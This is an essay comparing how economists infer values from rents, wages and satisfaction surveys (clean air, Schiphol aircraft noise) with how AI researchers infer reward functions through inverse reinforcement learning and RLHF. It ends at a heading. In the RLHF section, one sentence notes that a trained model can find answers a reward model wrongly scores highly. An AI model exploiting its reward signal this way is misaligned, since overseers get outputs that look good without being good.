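# What land prices and wages miss about people's values, and what that means for inferring rewards from behaviour

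## How values are read off choices, in markets and in machine learning

Revealed preference is a way of inferring what people value from what they choose among the options they have. Economists rely on it for things that nobody sells separately, such as quiet, clean air or safety at work. They call such a feature an amenity, or a disamenity if people dislike it. Amenities come attached to homes and jobs, so rents and wages hold information about how people value them. The obvious alternative is to ask people directly, and their answers are called stated preferences.

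Researchers in artificial intelligence have a similar problem. Training often needs a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for the system to maximise. In chess the rule is easy to write: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For most tasks nobody knows how to write it, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats two well-known examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. So researchers estimate the reward from experts' demonstrations, from clicks, or from people's verdicts on which of two outputs is better, which is called reward inference. Much of it uses the same equation that economists use to turn choices into values. The difference a value makes to observable choices is its behavioural trace, and both methods risk missing values that matter a great deal to people but leave only a faint trace.

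### Two flats

Two flats are alike except that one faces a busy road, and a tenant can move between them at no cost. If he is indifferent between them when the quiet flat costs 100 euros a month more, quiet is worth 100 euros a month to him. That sum is his willingness to pay, the most he would give up to get it.

An ordinary choice gives only a bound on what someone values. If a tenant takes the quiet flat at an extra 80 euros, quiet is worth at least 80 to him, and if he turns it down at 120, it is worth at most 120. For a closer estimate, an economist needs many such choices at different prices, or a market in which the price has already settled. The economist doesn't have to ask the tenant about noise, and the tenant has a reason to choose carefully because his choice affects what he pays. But the inference depends heavily on the two flats being otherwise alike and on the move costing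 nothing.

### The price of a feature and the price of a place

Real flats differ in dozens of ways. Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, treated a product as a bundle of measured characteristics and worked out what an observer can learn from the prices of bundles. The price of a flat is p(z), where z is its characteristics, such as floor area, quiet and distance from the centre. A hedonic price is the part of p that a statistical model attributes to one characteristic. Economists estimate it by regressing prices on characteristics.

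Each buyer in the model has a bid function, which gives the most she would pay for each possible bundle while staying equally well off. She does best at the bundle where her bid function just touches the market's price function. Smooth curves that just touch have the same slope at that point, so the slope of the price in a characteristic equals her willingness to pay for a little more of it. If one decibel less noise adds 4 euros to the monthly rent among flats like the one she picked, then one decibel less is worth 4 euros a month to her. If it were worth more, she would have taken a quieter flat, and if it were worth less, a noisier one.

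This holds for the marginal buyer, the one whose bid touches the price curve at that point. People who hate noise settle on quiet streets and people who hardly notice it settle by the road, so the slope on a quiet street measures how much the people who live there value a small change in noise. It doesn't directly measure what they would pay for a large change, or what anyone else would pay for a small one. Rosen warned that such data "generally contain less information than is commonly supposed". His derivation also assumes that all buyers perceive the same amount of each characteristic in a given product, that there are enough different products to make choice almost continuous, and that buyers can't split or combine products to get the mix of characteristics they want. For example, he noted that two six-foot cars are no substitute for a twelve-foot one, because nobody can drive both at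 once.

Roback (1982), in *Wages, rents, and the quality of life*, applied this kind of reasoning to whole cities, where wages adjust along with rents. Suppose a worker is indifferent between two cities, and in the sunny one she would pay 300 euros a month more in rent and earn 200 less after tax. Sun is then worth 500 euros a month to her, but an estimate based on rents alone would be 300. The other 200 is a compensating wage differential, the lower pay that workers accept for a better job or place (or the extra pay they require for a worse one) if they are free to choose. Roback also showed that if an amenity makes firms more productive, rents rise but wages may rise or fall, because workers will accept less to be there while firms can afford to pay more. The model assumes that moving is free, but Krupka and Donaldson observe in *Wages, Rents and Heterogeneous Moving Costs* that with moving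 costs its results still hold for the marginal migrant.

Roback's logic ranks cities by how high their living costs are relative to their wages, and the ranking depends heavily on how costs and wages are adjusted. Albouy (2008), in *Are Big Cities Bad Places to Live?*, found that earlier studies in effect scored a city as 0.25p − w, where p and w are the percentages by which its housing costs and wages exceed the national average. One of those studies ranked 185 American metropolitan areas, with Pueblo, Colorado, in the top three and New York 165th. After allowing for federal tax on wages, income that does not depend on where a household lives, and the higher price of other goods in expensive cities, Albouy arrived at 0.33p − 0.51w. For a city where housing is 40 percent more expensive than average and wages are 15 percent higher, the old formula gives −5 and the new one about +5.5, although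 the residents' choices are the same. On Albouy's figures Honolulu and Santa Barbara come top and New York is above average. His ranking also agrees better with popular guides and with what people say they prefer, which supports it but means that stated preferences were used to help validate a measure of revealed ones.

### The logit choice model

Few people choose as cleanly as the tenant with his threshold of exactly 100 euros. They hesitate, overlook things, and have reasons that an observer cannot see. A choice model links what a person values to the probability of each choice, and the most common one is the logit:

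P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(U(A) − U(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that someone picks A when offered A and B. U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of the two options, which are higher the more the person values them, and exp is the exponential function. The positive number b sets how strongly her choice depends on the difference in utility. When b is near zero, she picks each option about half the time, and when b is very large, she almost always picks the one she values more.

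The formula can be applied to the flats with utility measured in euros a month, quiet worth 100, and b set at 0.02. When the quiet flat costs 100 euros more, the two utilities are equal and the formula predicts that people choose each flat half the time. At a premium of 50 euros, the quiet flat's utility is 50 higher and people choose it 73 percent of the time. At 150 euros, they choose it 27 percent of the time. An analyst works backwards from the observed premiums and choices, looking for the values of U and b that make those choices most probable.

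The formula can be derived by supposing that a person's satisfaction with each option is its utility plus a random term, which stands for reasons the observer can't see, and that she picks the option with the highest total. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces this random utility model to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927 with normally distributed random terms. McFadden reports that if the terms are independent and share one distribution, only one distribution leads to the logit. Economists now call it the Gumbel or type I extreme value distribution. Much of its appeal is that it gives the probabilities in a simple formula, while normal terms need heavy computation once there are several options. With more than two options, the probability of A is exp(bU(A)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. Machine-learning researchers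 call this softmax.

The logit model is convenient, but it doesn't account for similarity between options. McFadden illustrates this with people who split evenly between a bicycle and a pony. If they are also offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour, half should still choose the pony, but the logit predicts that a third will choose each option.

Daniel McFadden, starting with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), made the formula a practical tool for estimating demand. U is usually a weighted sum of an option's features, including its price. Dividing the weight on quiet by the weight on rent gives willingness to pay for quiet. In 1987 the economist John Rust extended the method to decisions whose effects unfold over time. The extended method replaces U(A) with a quantity usually written Q(s, a), which is the reward for taking action a in situation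 s plus the discounted value of whatever is likely to follow.

Machine-learning researchers derived the same expression in a different way. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst considers every pattern of behaviour that matches the expert's on certain measured features and picks the most random one, to avoid assuming more than the data require. The solution is a softmax in Q. Rawat and Rust call the two approaches nearly isomorphic. A third version, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, is used to train chatbots. There U(A) is a score r(x, A) for answer A to prompt x, and b is usually fixed at 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* by Rawat (2026) identifies the Bradley-Terry model as a binary logit and traces a line from McFadden through Rust to maximum-entropy methods and chatbot training. That line describes the mathematics better than the history, since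 Rawat and Rust say that the econometric and machine-learning traditions began independently.

The traditions disagree about why choices look random. Suppose a tenant rents a noisy flat although the model ranks a quiet one higher. An econometrician in Rust's tradition assumes that the noisy flat had some merit the tenant could see and the observer could not. The maximum-entropy version includes a preference for randomising one's choices, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify as economics. Others treat the choice as a slip. The fitted probabilities can be identical, even though the tenant chose well by her own standards on the first account and made a mistake on the third. None of the three accounts explains mistakes that run consistently in one direction. Rawat and Rust recognise this problem. They note that people are evidently not perfect optimisers, since the program AlphaZero beats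 every human at chess, and that there is little work on how to infer the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly.

Choice probabilities in the logit model also depend only on b times the difference in utility, so adding 10 to both utilities changes no probability, and neither does doubling the utilities while halving b. In housing, rent is one of the features, so utility can be measured in euros. Chatbot answers normally come without a price, so the scores that researchers infer from comparing them have no natural unit, and researchers can't use them to work out a willingness to pay.

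### Learning a reward from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from demonstrations of someone acting over time. The analyst has a record of situations and actions, say a taxi driver's position at each junction and the turn he took, and a list of features that might matter, such as distance and traffic. She guesses how much weight the driver gives each feature, computes how someone with those weights would drive, and adjusts the weights until the result matches the record. In an early application to taxi routes in Pittsburgh, by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, the method correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths held back for testing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model with 360 million parameters,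 and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. A developer could instead train a system to copy the recorded behaviour, but people who use IRL hope that the reward will carry over to situations the record does not contain, much as economists who had estimated Danish car buyers' preferences could predict the effect of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. This depends on finding the right reward, and many different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

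Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from judgements instead. Developers take a language model trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then have it produce pairs of answers to the same prompt, and paid annotators mark the better answer in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the annotators' judgements are as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model is usually a language model in which developers have replaced the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. Finally, the developers train the original model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Without the penalty, the model finds answers that the reward model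 wrongly scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a system could learn from such comparisons without a hand-written reward. Rawat describes RLHF as the predominant method for aligning large language models.

### Many people set a price

No single tenant sets the rent. In Rosen's model, it depends on both buyers' tastes and producers' costs. If 1,000 tenants have valuations of quiet spread evenly between 0 and 200 euros a month, and there are 300 quiet flats, the 300 who value quiet most get them. The rent premium for quiet settles at about 140 euros, the lowest valuation among those 300. If builders add another 200 quiet flats, the premium falls to about 100 euros, even though every tenant values quiet as much as before. Most of the people in quiet flats would have paid more than they do.

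Reward inference usually begins with individual choices, such as a driver turning left or an annotator preferring the second of two answers. These choices are observed directly rather than through a market, so an analyst with enough of them from each person could estimate everyone's values separately. In practice, developers tend to pool them. If 70 percent of the pooled verdicts favour one answer, every annotator may be wavering but leaning that way, or 70 percent of annotators may be certain and the other 30 percent equally certain of the opposite. McFadden pointed out that a random utility model treats one wavering person and a divided population as formally equivalent. Rawat argues that pooled comparisons therefore give a single score that also reflects how the developers sampled the comparisons and fitted the model, rather than a neutral human preference. In a market, people with strong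 feelings can outbid the rest if they have the money, whereas each verdict in a pooled set normally counts once, whatever the annotator's income or strength of feeling.

### When a choice reveals a value in full

An observer can infer the full value people place on something from their choices only if six conditions hold. If one fails, the estimate may be too small, too large, zero, or have the wrong sign.

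1. The options differ in the thing valued. If every flat in town is equally noisy, no rent can reflect a dislike of noise. If both of a chatbot's answers contain the same error, the annotator's verdict holds no information about how much the error matters.

2. The chooser perceives the difference. A tenant who views the flat on a Sunday morning may not notice the road. An annotator may prefer the more fluent of two answers because she cannot tell that its arithmetic is wrong.

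3. The chooser can act on the difference cheaply. The tenant moved for nothing, but real tenants pay movers and leave neighbours behind, and they will put up with a good deal of noise before they go. Someone who dislikes a social network may stay on it because her friends are there.

4. The choice secures the thing for the chooser. Whoever rents the quiet flat gets the quiet. A person who wants a distant coastline to stay unspoilt cannot buy that by choosing one flat or one job over another, so the wish may change nothing she does in a market. Annotators are in an odd position here too, since they pick answers that somebody else will use.

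5. The observer can separate the thing from what comes with it. The quiet flat may also be the one at the back with no sun, and then the rent gap mixes the two. A driver who avoids a hill may be avoiding the traffic on it. If the more accurate answers in a set of comparisons are nearly always the longer ones, a reward model may learn to favour length.

6. The people observed stand for those whose values matter. Rents reflect people who can afford to bid, and the slope at any point reflects the marginal bidder. Taxi drivers' routes may be a poor guide to what nervous motorists want. In RLHF the people observed are whichever contractors the developer hired, and if they are not representative, Rawat notes, the resulting model does not optimise society's preferences.

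## Clean air and house prices

Estimates from house prices have put a low value on clean air for decades. A 1995 review of 37 American studies by Smith and Huang found estimates that varied widely, and some implied that people would pay to have dirtier air. Sullivan (2016), in *The True Cost of Air Pollution*, notes that the typical estimate is a fraction of the cost of the deaths that pollution causes, although house prices respond to school funding, crime risk and the risk of childhood cancer. People may care less about clean air than about these things, but two of the six conditions above may also fail, because moving to cleaner air can be expensive and people may not know how dirty their air is.

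### When moving is expensive

Suppose the tenant who values quiet at 100 euros a month lives in the noisy flat, and moving would cost him 2,520 euros in money and trouble. Over a three-year stay, that comes to 70 euros a month, so he will move only if the quiet flat costs less than 30 euros a month extra. An analyst who sees him refuse at 40 euros and accept at 20, but forgets the cost of moving, will conclude that quiet is worth about 30 euros a month to him.

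If he already lived in the quiet flat, the error would run the other way. He would stay until the rent gap passed 170 euros, and the same analyst would conclude that he values quiet at 170. Moving costs therefore lead analysts to undervalue an amenity only if people tend to start out in places with less of it. *Migration and Hedonic Valuation* (Bayer, Keohane and Timmins, 2006) adds moving costs to Roback's model. In this version, the value of slightly cleaner air is the sum of the extra housing cost, the income given up, and the extra moving cost of reaching the cleaner place. A conventional hedonic estimate leaves out the extra moving cost. If every move cost the same regardless of destination, that extra cost would be zero and Roback's result would still hold.

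The main drawback of moving to another city is leaving family and familiar surroundings. In the 2000 census data that Bayer and colleagues used, between 58 and 79 percent of American household heads lived in the region where they were born, depending on the region. Few of them would leave for modestly cleaner air. Crime and school funding often differ between neighbourhoods of the same city, where moving is easier, which may partly explain why house prices reflect them better than they reflect air quality.

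### Choosing among 242 cities

Bayer and colleagues modelled the choice of city directly. They fitted a logit model to data on 10,000 household heads under 35 from each of the 1990 and 2000 censuses, living in 242 metropolitan areas. A city's appeal to a household in the model depends on the income the head could expect there, on whether the city lies outside the head's state or region of birth, and on a constant for everything else the city offers to all households alike. A city that attracts more people than incomes and birthplaces would predict gets a higher constant. The researchers then adjusted the constants for housing costs and estimated how they changed over the decade as particulate pollution rose or fell.

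A simple comparison at this step would mislead, because pollution often comes with factories and jobs, which attract people and raise rents. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a source of variation in pollution that has no other link to a city's appeal. They chose pollution from sources at least 80 kilometres away, which they calculated with a model of how emissions from nearly 6,000 sources spread across American counties. For example, one of the largest distant contributors to particulates in Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina, was a coal-fired power plant in Tennessee, which was nearly 800 kilometres away and so didn't provide jobs in Raleigh-Durham.

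They estimated that a 1 percent fall in particulates is worth 0.34 to 0.42 percent of income. That makes a reduction of one microgram per cubic metre worth 149 to 185 dollars a year to the median household, in 1982–84 dollars. A conventional hedonic model, fitted to the same data with the same instrument, gave 55 dollars, about a third as much. Without the instrument, the location-choice model gave only 69 dollars. At the lower estimate, the difference in air between New Haven and the cleaner Raleigh-Durham area was worth about 2,360 dollars a year to someone on New Haven's average income of 23,558 dollars.

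*Willingness to Pay for Clean Air in China* (Freeman, Liang and colleagues, 2017) found a larger difference between estimates with and without moving costs. Chinese migrants need a local household registration, or hukou, for equal access to schools and medical care, which makes moving costs especially high. The conventional model gave clean air a negative value. With moving costs included, the median household would pay about 21.70 dollars for one unit less of PM2.5, the finest particles that monitors routinely measure. But the study uses the same kind of location-choice model, so it does little to test the model's assumptions.

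### How much of the gap moving costs explain

The estimated moving costs are strange when taken literally. Bayer and colleagues put the cost of leaving one's birth state at 4.31, measured in the logarithm of income. Someone with no special liking for a city elsewhere would need about 74 times her income to make up for leaving. The number is large because the estimated response to income is weak. In the fitted model, people choose a city outside their birth state about one-eighteenth as often as an equally attractive one inside it, while doubling the income on offer raises the odds of choosing a city by only about 60 percent. The "moving cost" also includes every other reason for staying, such as never having thought of leaving.

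The value of clean air depends on the same weak response to income, because the researchers divide by it to turn a city's appeal into money. They had to predict what each person would have earned in the cities she did not choose. Errors in those predictions would tend to make people look less responsive to income than they are, which would inflate the estimates of both the value of clean air and the cost of moving. The conventional estimate does not use these predictions, so the errors could explain some of the gap between the two estimates. Bayer and colleagues' reported checks concern the second step. The results changed little with the share of income spent on housing or the design of the instrument, but including city population cut the value of clean air by just under 20 percent.

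A more direct test is to remove moving costs from a location-choice model. Sinha, Caulkins and Cropper (2021) did this in *The value of climate amenities*, using data on Americans aged 25 to 55. With income measured after tax, the average values for a winter one degree Fahrenheit warmer and a summer one degree cooler were as follows.

| Method | Warmer winter | Cooler summer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic model | $174 | $536 |
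| Location choice with moving costs | $382 | $522 |
| Location choice without moving costs | $326 | $339 |

For winters, the location-choice model gives about twice the hedonic value with or without moving costs. For summers, the two methods agree when moving costs are included and disagree when they are left out. With income before tax, removing moving costs cuts the location-choice value of summers from 627 to 386 dollars, but that of winters only from 518 to 491. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they don't support the idea that moving costs explain the whole difference between the methods. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Discrete Choice Approaches to Valuing Urban Amenities Yield Different Results* (2018), gives a second cause. In a location-choice model, a city's large population counts as evidence that people like it, while a hedonic model uses only wages and housing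 costs.

The estimate also depends on which places the model lets people choose among. Hamilton and Phaneuf (2015), in *An Integrated Model of Regional and Local Residential Sorting*, roughly reproduced the result of Bayer and colleagues, with a value of 232 dollars a year in 1990 money. When they let households choose a neighbourhood as well as a city, the figure rose to 371 dollars. So moving costs very probably hide some of the value of clean air, but the factor of three depends on the two models that Bayer and colleagues compared.

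### What ordinary housing data can recover

Earlier estimates may also be low because the studies did not separate the effect of dirty air on house prices from the effect of the jobs that come with it. In 2005 Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone used the American Clean Air Act as a quasi-experiment, in which a rule changes conditions in some places but not in similar ones. Counties that broke the pollution limit faced stricter regulation than counties that met it. Chay and Greenstone found that a 1 percent fall in particulates raised house prices by 0.20 to 0.35 percent, which has the expected sign and is larger than most earlier estimates. Bayer and colleagues convert this to about 22 dollars a year per unit, a seventh of the lower figure they estimate themselves. They attribute part of the difference to rising incomes between the 1970s and the 1990s, and say that their own estimate may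 also include the effects of other pollutants.

Bell, Calder-Wang and Zhong (2023), in *Pricing Neighborhood Amenities*, argue that a quasi-experiment isn't always necessary. American homes tend to cost more where the air is dirtier, even after the researchers control for income. To capture what else those places offer, they ranked places by migration, using PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages. A place ranks high if it attracts people, and higher still if they come from places that also rank high. The researchers then estimated how rank varies with price and pollution. Suppose that homes costing 1 percent more are in places that rank 2 points higher and that, at a given price, one more unit of pollution goes with a rank 4 points higher. The dirtier place must have other attractions if buyers will pay the same for it. So among places of equal rank, one more unit of pollution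 goes with a price 2 percent lower. On real data, the method gave the expected negative sign and a result similar to Chay and Greenstone's.

The method works only if migration rank is unrelated to air quality once a place's other qualities are held fixed. Bell and colleagues think this is reasonable because most people move for reasons other than air quality. But the location-choice models use migration as evidence that people value clean air. To the extent that this is right, migration rank partly measures air quality.

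Even a perfect version of the method would only recover the trade-off that buyers face in the market. In the example of the two flats, a perfect comparison of rents could find a gap of exactly 30 euros even though quiet is worth 100 euros to the tenant. Bell and colleagues, like Chay and Greenstone, give good reason to think that researchers can measure the price of clean air accurately, but they don't show that this price equals its value to people when moving is costly.

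### Pollution that people could not see in the data

Before 2012, people in China had little information about fine particles (PM2.5). The official air quality index left them out and covered only some cities, and local governments could manipulate it. Residents often mistook smog for fog. The government then began publishing hourly PM2.5 readings in 74 major cities by the end of 2012, another 116 by October 2013 and the remaining 177 by November 2014. Gao, Song and Timmins (2021) used this release in *The Role of Information in the Rosen-Roback Framework* to study how hedonic prices change when people learn about the thing being priced.

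They measured pollution by satellite, so they had comparable figures from before and after the release. They combined these with survey data on workers' incomes in 2011, 2013 and 2015, adjusted for local housing costs. Because pollution and prosperity go together in China too, they used smoke blown in from large power plants more than 50 kilometres away as an instrument. If people dislike pollution and know about it, incomes should be higher relative to housing costs in dirtier cities. The median worker's implied willingness to pay for one unit less of PM2.5 was 171 yuan a year before the release and 336 yuan afterwards. In the researchers' model, the hedonic price is the true value multiplied by a perception factor, which equals 1 if people judge differences in pollution correctly. They estimated that this factor was 0.51 before the release.

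The evidence for a rise is stronger than the evidence for a doubling, because the increase is statistically distinguishable from zero but the estimate behind the 171 yuan is not. The design also does not show that 336 yuan is the fully informed value. The government encouraged the media to spread the readings, and the publicity may have taught people about the health effects of PM2.5 as well as its level, or alarmed them more than the risk justified. Other behaviour fits the view that information mattered. Gao and colleagues report a sharp increase in sales of indoor air filters. Du (2019), in *Competing with Clean Air*, found that after the release, admission cut-offs at higher-ranked colleges in dirty cities fell by 0.3 percent for arts students and 0.6 percent for science students, though cut-offs at third-tier colleges did not change.

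### Ignorance and moving costs as separate problems

A tenant facing a moving cost knows what he wants but can't get it cheaply. His choice is sensible given that cost, so an analyst who can measure the cost can adjust for it. A tenant who doesn't know about the noise hasn't weighed it at all, much like a rater who prefers a chatbot's answer because she missed an error in it. To adjust for his ignorance, the analyst would need to know what he believed when he chose.

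Larger differences between places reduce the proportional error from a fixed moving cost, but not the proportional error from misperception. Suppose one tenant faces the 70-euro moving cost and another perceives only half of any difference in noise. For an improvement worth 100 euros, the analyst would estimate 30 from the first tenant and 50 from the second. For one worth 400, the estimates would be 330 and 200. If one tenant has both problems, he perceives a 100-euro improvement as worth 50, which is less than the cost of moving. He stays in the noisy flat even when the quiet one costs no more, so the analyst can't tell from his choice that he values quiet.

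The two problems need different remedies. Publishing pollution readings can correct false beliefs, but it doesn't make moving easier, so researchers also need a better model of moving costs. China had both problems. Gao and colleagues allowed for moving costs only roughly, by recording whether each worker held a local hukou and by correcting for people's tendency to move where they earn unusually well. If moving costs lower estimates in China as much as Freeman and colleagues suggest, even 336 yuan may be too low. Surveys of life satisfaction offer one check, because people can report how they feel about where they live without moving.

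### Prices that change while tastes stay the same

The price of clean air also depends on how many homes builders can add. *Where does Air Quality Matter?* (Chakma and Krause, 2024) compares Los Angeles, where geography and regulation limit building, with Atlanta, where building is easier. Between 2000 and 2010, PM2.5 fell by 31 percent in Los Angeles and 26 percent in Atlanta. Real house prices rose by 72 percent and population by 3 percent in Los Angeles, while prices rose by 5 percent and population by 24 percent in Atlanta. Much else changed in both cities, so the researchers isolated the effect of federal limits on PM2.5 across more than 25,000 neighbourhoods. Where building was hardest, one unit less pollution raised house prices by 8.7 percent. Where it was easiest, prices showed no clear change but population grew by 5.7 percent. Accounting for differences in the ease of building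 raised their estimate of the value of clean air by between 12 and 117 percent, depending on how they measured that ease.

Credit can have a similar effect. When 1,000 households competed for 300 quiet flats in the earlier example, the premium settled at about 140 euros a month. Suppose the flats are for sale, and lenders deny half of the households the larger mortgage a quiet flat requires, regardless of their tastes. The other 500 households now compete for the same 300 flats, and the premium falls to about 80 euros a month. When lenders relax the rule, the premium returns to 140, though nobody's dislike of noise has changed. A slow housing search can do the same if half of the households have to settle on a flat before they find a quiet one. Job search has a comparable effect on wages.

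A change in a hedonic price over time is therefore weak evidence of a change in what people want or know, unless the researcher can rule out changes in the market. Gao and colleagues partly did this by comparing cities that received the readings at different times, and by allowing each region and each tier of city its own year-to-year changes. A nationwide loosening of credit would explain their result only if it happened to raise the price of clean air more in the cities that already had the readings.

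## Aircraft noise around Amsterdam airport

When Dutch politicians debated whether Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, should expand and compensate its neighbours for the noise, they needed a figure for the harm. House prices may not have reflected it well, because many residents could not easily move. Van Praag and Baarsma (2004), in *Using Happiness Surveys to Value Intangibles*, instead asked people living near the airport and farther away how satisfied they were with their lives, then calculated how much extra income would make up for the noise.

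### Satisfaction as a test of prices

Suppose two households have the same income, size and age, but one lives under a flight path and the other on a quiet street. If lower housing costs fully compensate the first household for the noise, the two should be equally satisfied with life, and noise should be unrelated to satisfaction across the whole area. If the household under the flight path is less satisfied, the saving is too small. A researcher can run this test without knowing the size of the saving, but she must not hold housing costs fixed, because cheaper housing is how the market compensates households for noise.

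Van Praag and Baarsma call the shortfall the residual cost, which is the extra income the household under the flight path would need to be as satisfied as the other household. The total cost of noise is the price discount plus this residual. The tenant who values quiet at 100 euros a month but stays in the noisy flat because of moving costs has a residual cost of 70 euros if his rent is 30 euros lower than the quiet flat's. If the government fixes both rents at the same level, his residual cost is the full 100 euros.

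Van Praag and Baarsma expected a large residual around Schiphol because moving house there was difficult. About 70 percent of the housing in the Amsterdam area was social housing, open only to households below an income limit, and in 2002 the wait for a home was about eight and a half years. The government also controlled private rents, and tenants could stay more or less permanently, so giving up a home was risky. Respondents had lived in their homes for 13 years on average. Van Praag and Baarsma add that moving costs may also keep owners near a runway that opened after they bought their houses.

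### The survey

In 1998 the researchers posted a questionnaire to a random sample of households within 50 kilometres of the airport. They worried that people would exaggerate if they knew compensation might depend on their answers, a common problem in surveys that ask directly about willingness to pay. So they presented the questionnaire, which had 51 sets of questions, as a general survey of health, well-being and living conditions. One set asked how often each of nine sources of noise, from trains to neighbours, was a nuisance. About half the respondents said aircraft bothered them regularly, often or always.

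The researchers measured life satisfaction with Cantril's ladder, which social scientists have used since 1965. Respondents place themselves on a ladder from 1, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Nearly two-thirds chose 7 or 8. The researchers also had the official noise level for each postcode, which covers about 12 households. This was given in Kosten units, a Dutch measure that combines the loudness of aircraft with the number of flights and gives extra weight to evenings and nights.

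Only 17 percent of the households replied, so there were 1,400 respondents. The survey was anonymous and the researchers couldn't tell who had answered, so they sent everyone a single reminder. They report that the sample resembled the population on the characteristics they could check. People who fill in long questionnaires may still differ from others in how much noise bothers them, but the survey's subject was general, so residents angry about noise had no special reason to reply.

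### Measured noise and perceived noise

Van Praag and Baarsma first related people's positions on the ladder to income, family size, age and measured noise, and allowed noise to matter less in homes with noise insulation. The coefficient on noise was negative but smaller than its standard error, so this attempt showed no clear effect. By this test, prices might have fully compensated residents for the noise.

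The researchers argued instead that satisfaction depends on noise as people experience it. They estimated how perceived noise varies with measured noise and with people's circumstances. At the same measured level, people reported more nuisance if they were at home during the day, had a garden, had a larger family or spent more on housing. When they replaced measured noise with perceived noise in the satisfaction equation, the researchers found a clear negative effect.

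This step is the weakest part of the study. Respondents reported perceived noise and life satisfaction in the same questionnaire, and someone in low spirits may both complain more about aircraft and rate her life lower. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO (2019), reports that noise exposure explains only about a third of the variation in individuals' annoyance. Personal sensitivity and attitudes to the source of the noise also matter. Van Praag and Baarsma have to assume that annoyance from louder aircraft lowers satisfaction as much as annoyance from a sensitive temperament. Their two results don't contradict each other, though, because the estimate for measured noise is so imprecise that it is compatible both with no effect and with the effect they found through perceived noise.

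### The income that offsets the noise

In the equation with perceived noise, y is a household's net monthly income, f is its size and N is perceived noise. I is 1 if the home has noise insulation and 0 if it does not. Satisfaction W is then

W = (0.5039 + 0.3061 ln f) ln y − (0.1126 − 0.0736 I) N + terms for family size and age

W is a continuous score, and each step of the ladder covers a range of W. Income is entered as its natural logarithm, ln, so equal percentage changes in income have equal effects. Perceived noise rises by 0.3445 for each one-unit increase in ln K, where K is measured noise in Kosten units.

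The compensation is the rise in income that would leave W unchanged when noise increases. At the average ln f of 0.6743, one unit of ln y adds 0.710 to satisfaction. In a home without insulation, one unit of ln K subtracts 0.1126 × 0.3445, or 0.0388. Dividing 0.0388 by 0.710 gives 0.0546, so a household needs about 0.055 percent more income for each 1 percent more noise. With insulation, it needs 0.0189 percent more. The table shows the extra income needed for larger changes in noise.

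| Increase in noise (Kosten units) | Without insulation | With insulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 2.24% | 0.77% |
| 30 to 40 | 1.58% | 0.54% |
| 40 to 50 | 1.23% | 0.43% |

A household with an income of 1,500 euros a month would need 33.60 euros a month to compensate for a noise increase from 20 to 30 units, or 11.55 euros if its home is insulated. A household with twice the income would receive twice as much, which Van Praag and Baarsma admit is hard to defend politically. They calculated that compensating the roughly 148,000 households exposed to more than 20 units for the noise above that level would cost about 100 million euros a year, or 2.73 euros per airport passenger.

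Insulation is worth 22.05 euros a month to the household, the difference between 33.60 and 11.55 euros. At 5 percent interest, that equals a single payment of 5,292 euros, so the researchers advise insulating such a home if the work costs less than that. But their equation has no separate term for living in an insulated home. If these homes are also better in other ways, the estimated benefit of insulation will include some of the satisfaction that comes from those other advantages. That may have happened, because in the equation with measured noise, satisfaction in insulated homes rose with the noise level. House prices in Minneapolis provide separate evidence that soundproofing helps. Friedt and Cohen (2016) found that between 1990 and 2014 aircraft noise slowed the rise in value of homes that didn't qualify for a soundproofing programme, but had no such effect on homes that did.

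### What happened to house prices

Van Praag and Baarsma treat the residual as the whole cost of noise, because they found no sign that noise lowered what people around Schiphol paid for housing. This would make the area unusual. They report that in earlier hedonic studies, one more unit of noise lowered house prices by about 0.6 percent on average. At that rate, 20 more units would reduce the price of a $200,000 home to $176,000. Individual estimates ran from 0.15 to 3.57 percent, partly because countries measured noise differently. *Planes Overhead* (Allroggen, Hansman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in the United States. It studied flight path and runway changes that residents had not anticipated at three large airports, and found that one more decibel lowers house prices by 0.6 to 1.0 percent.

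The Schiphol result depends on what respondents were paying for their homes, which may differ from what the homes would have sold for. An owner's mortgage depends on the price when he bought, and a tenant's controlled rent depends largely on when he moved in, so neither would reflect a noise discount that appeared later. In *Geluidsnormen voor Schiphol* (2006), the Dutch government's economic research agency, CPB, analysed 66,635 sales in the area between 1999 and 2003 and found that each decibel of aircraft noise above 45 lowered the price by about 0.8 percent. *Monetary valuation of aircraft noise* (Dekkers and van der Straaten, 2009) estimates the benefit of one decibel less at 1,459 euros per house, or 574 million euros for the whole area.

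CPB converts the 1,459 euros into 102 euros a year, using an interest rate of 7 percent, and estimates that an increase from 20 to 30 Kosten units adds about two decibels. The discount in sale prices near Schiphol for that increase is therefore about 17 euros a month on an average home, compared with a residual of 33.60 euros for a household on 1,500 euros. But adding the two would overstate the cost for many households. Tenants with controlled rents get no discount, so their loss of satisfaction is already the full cost. Recent buyers do get the discount, but their residual is probably smaller than the survey's figure, which combines both groups.

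### Tolerance, adaptation and the meaning of a 7

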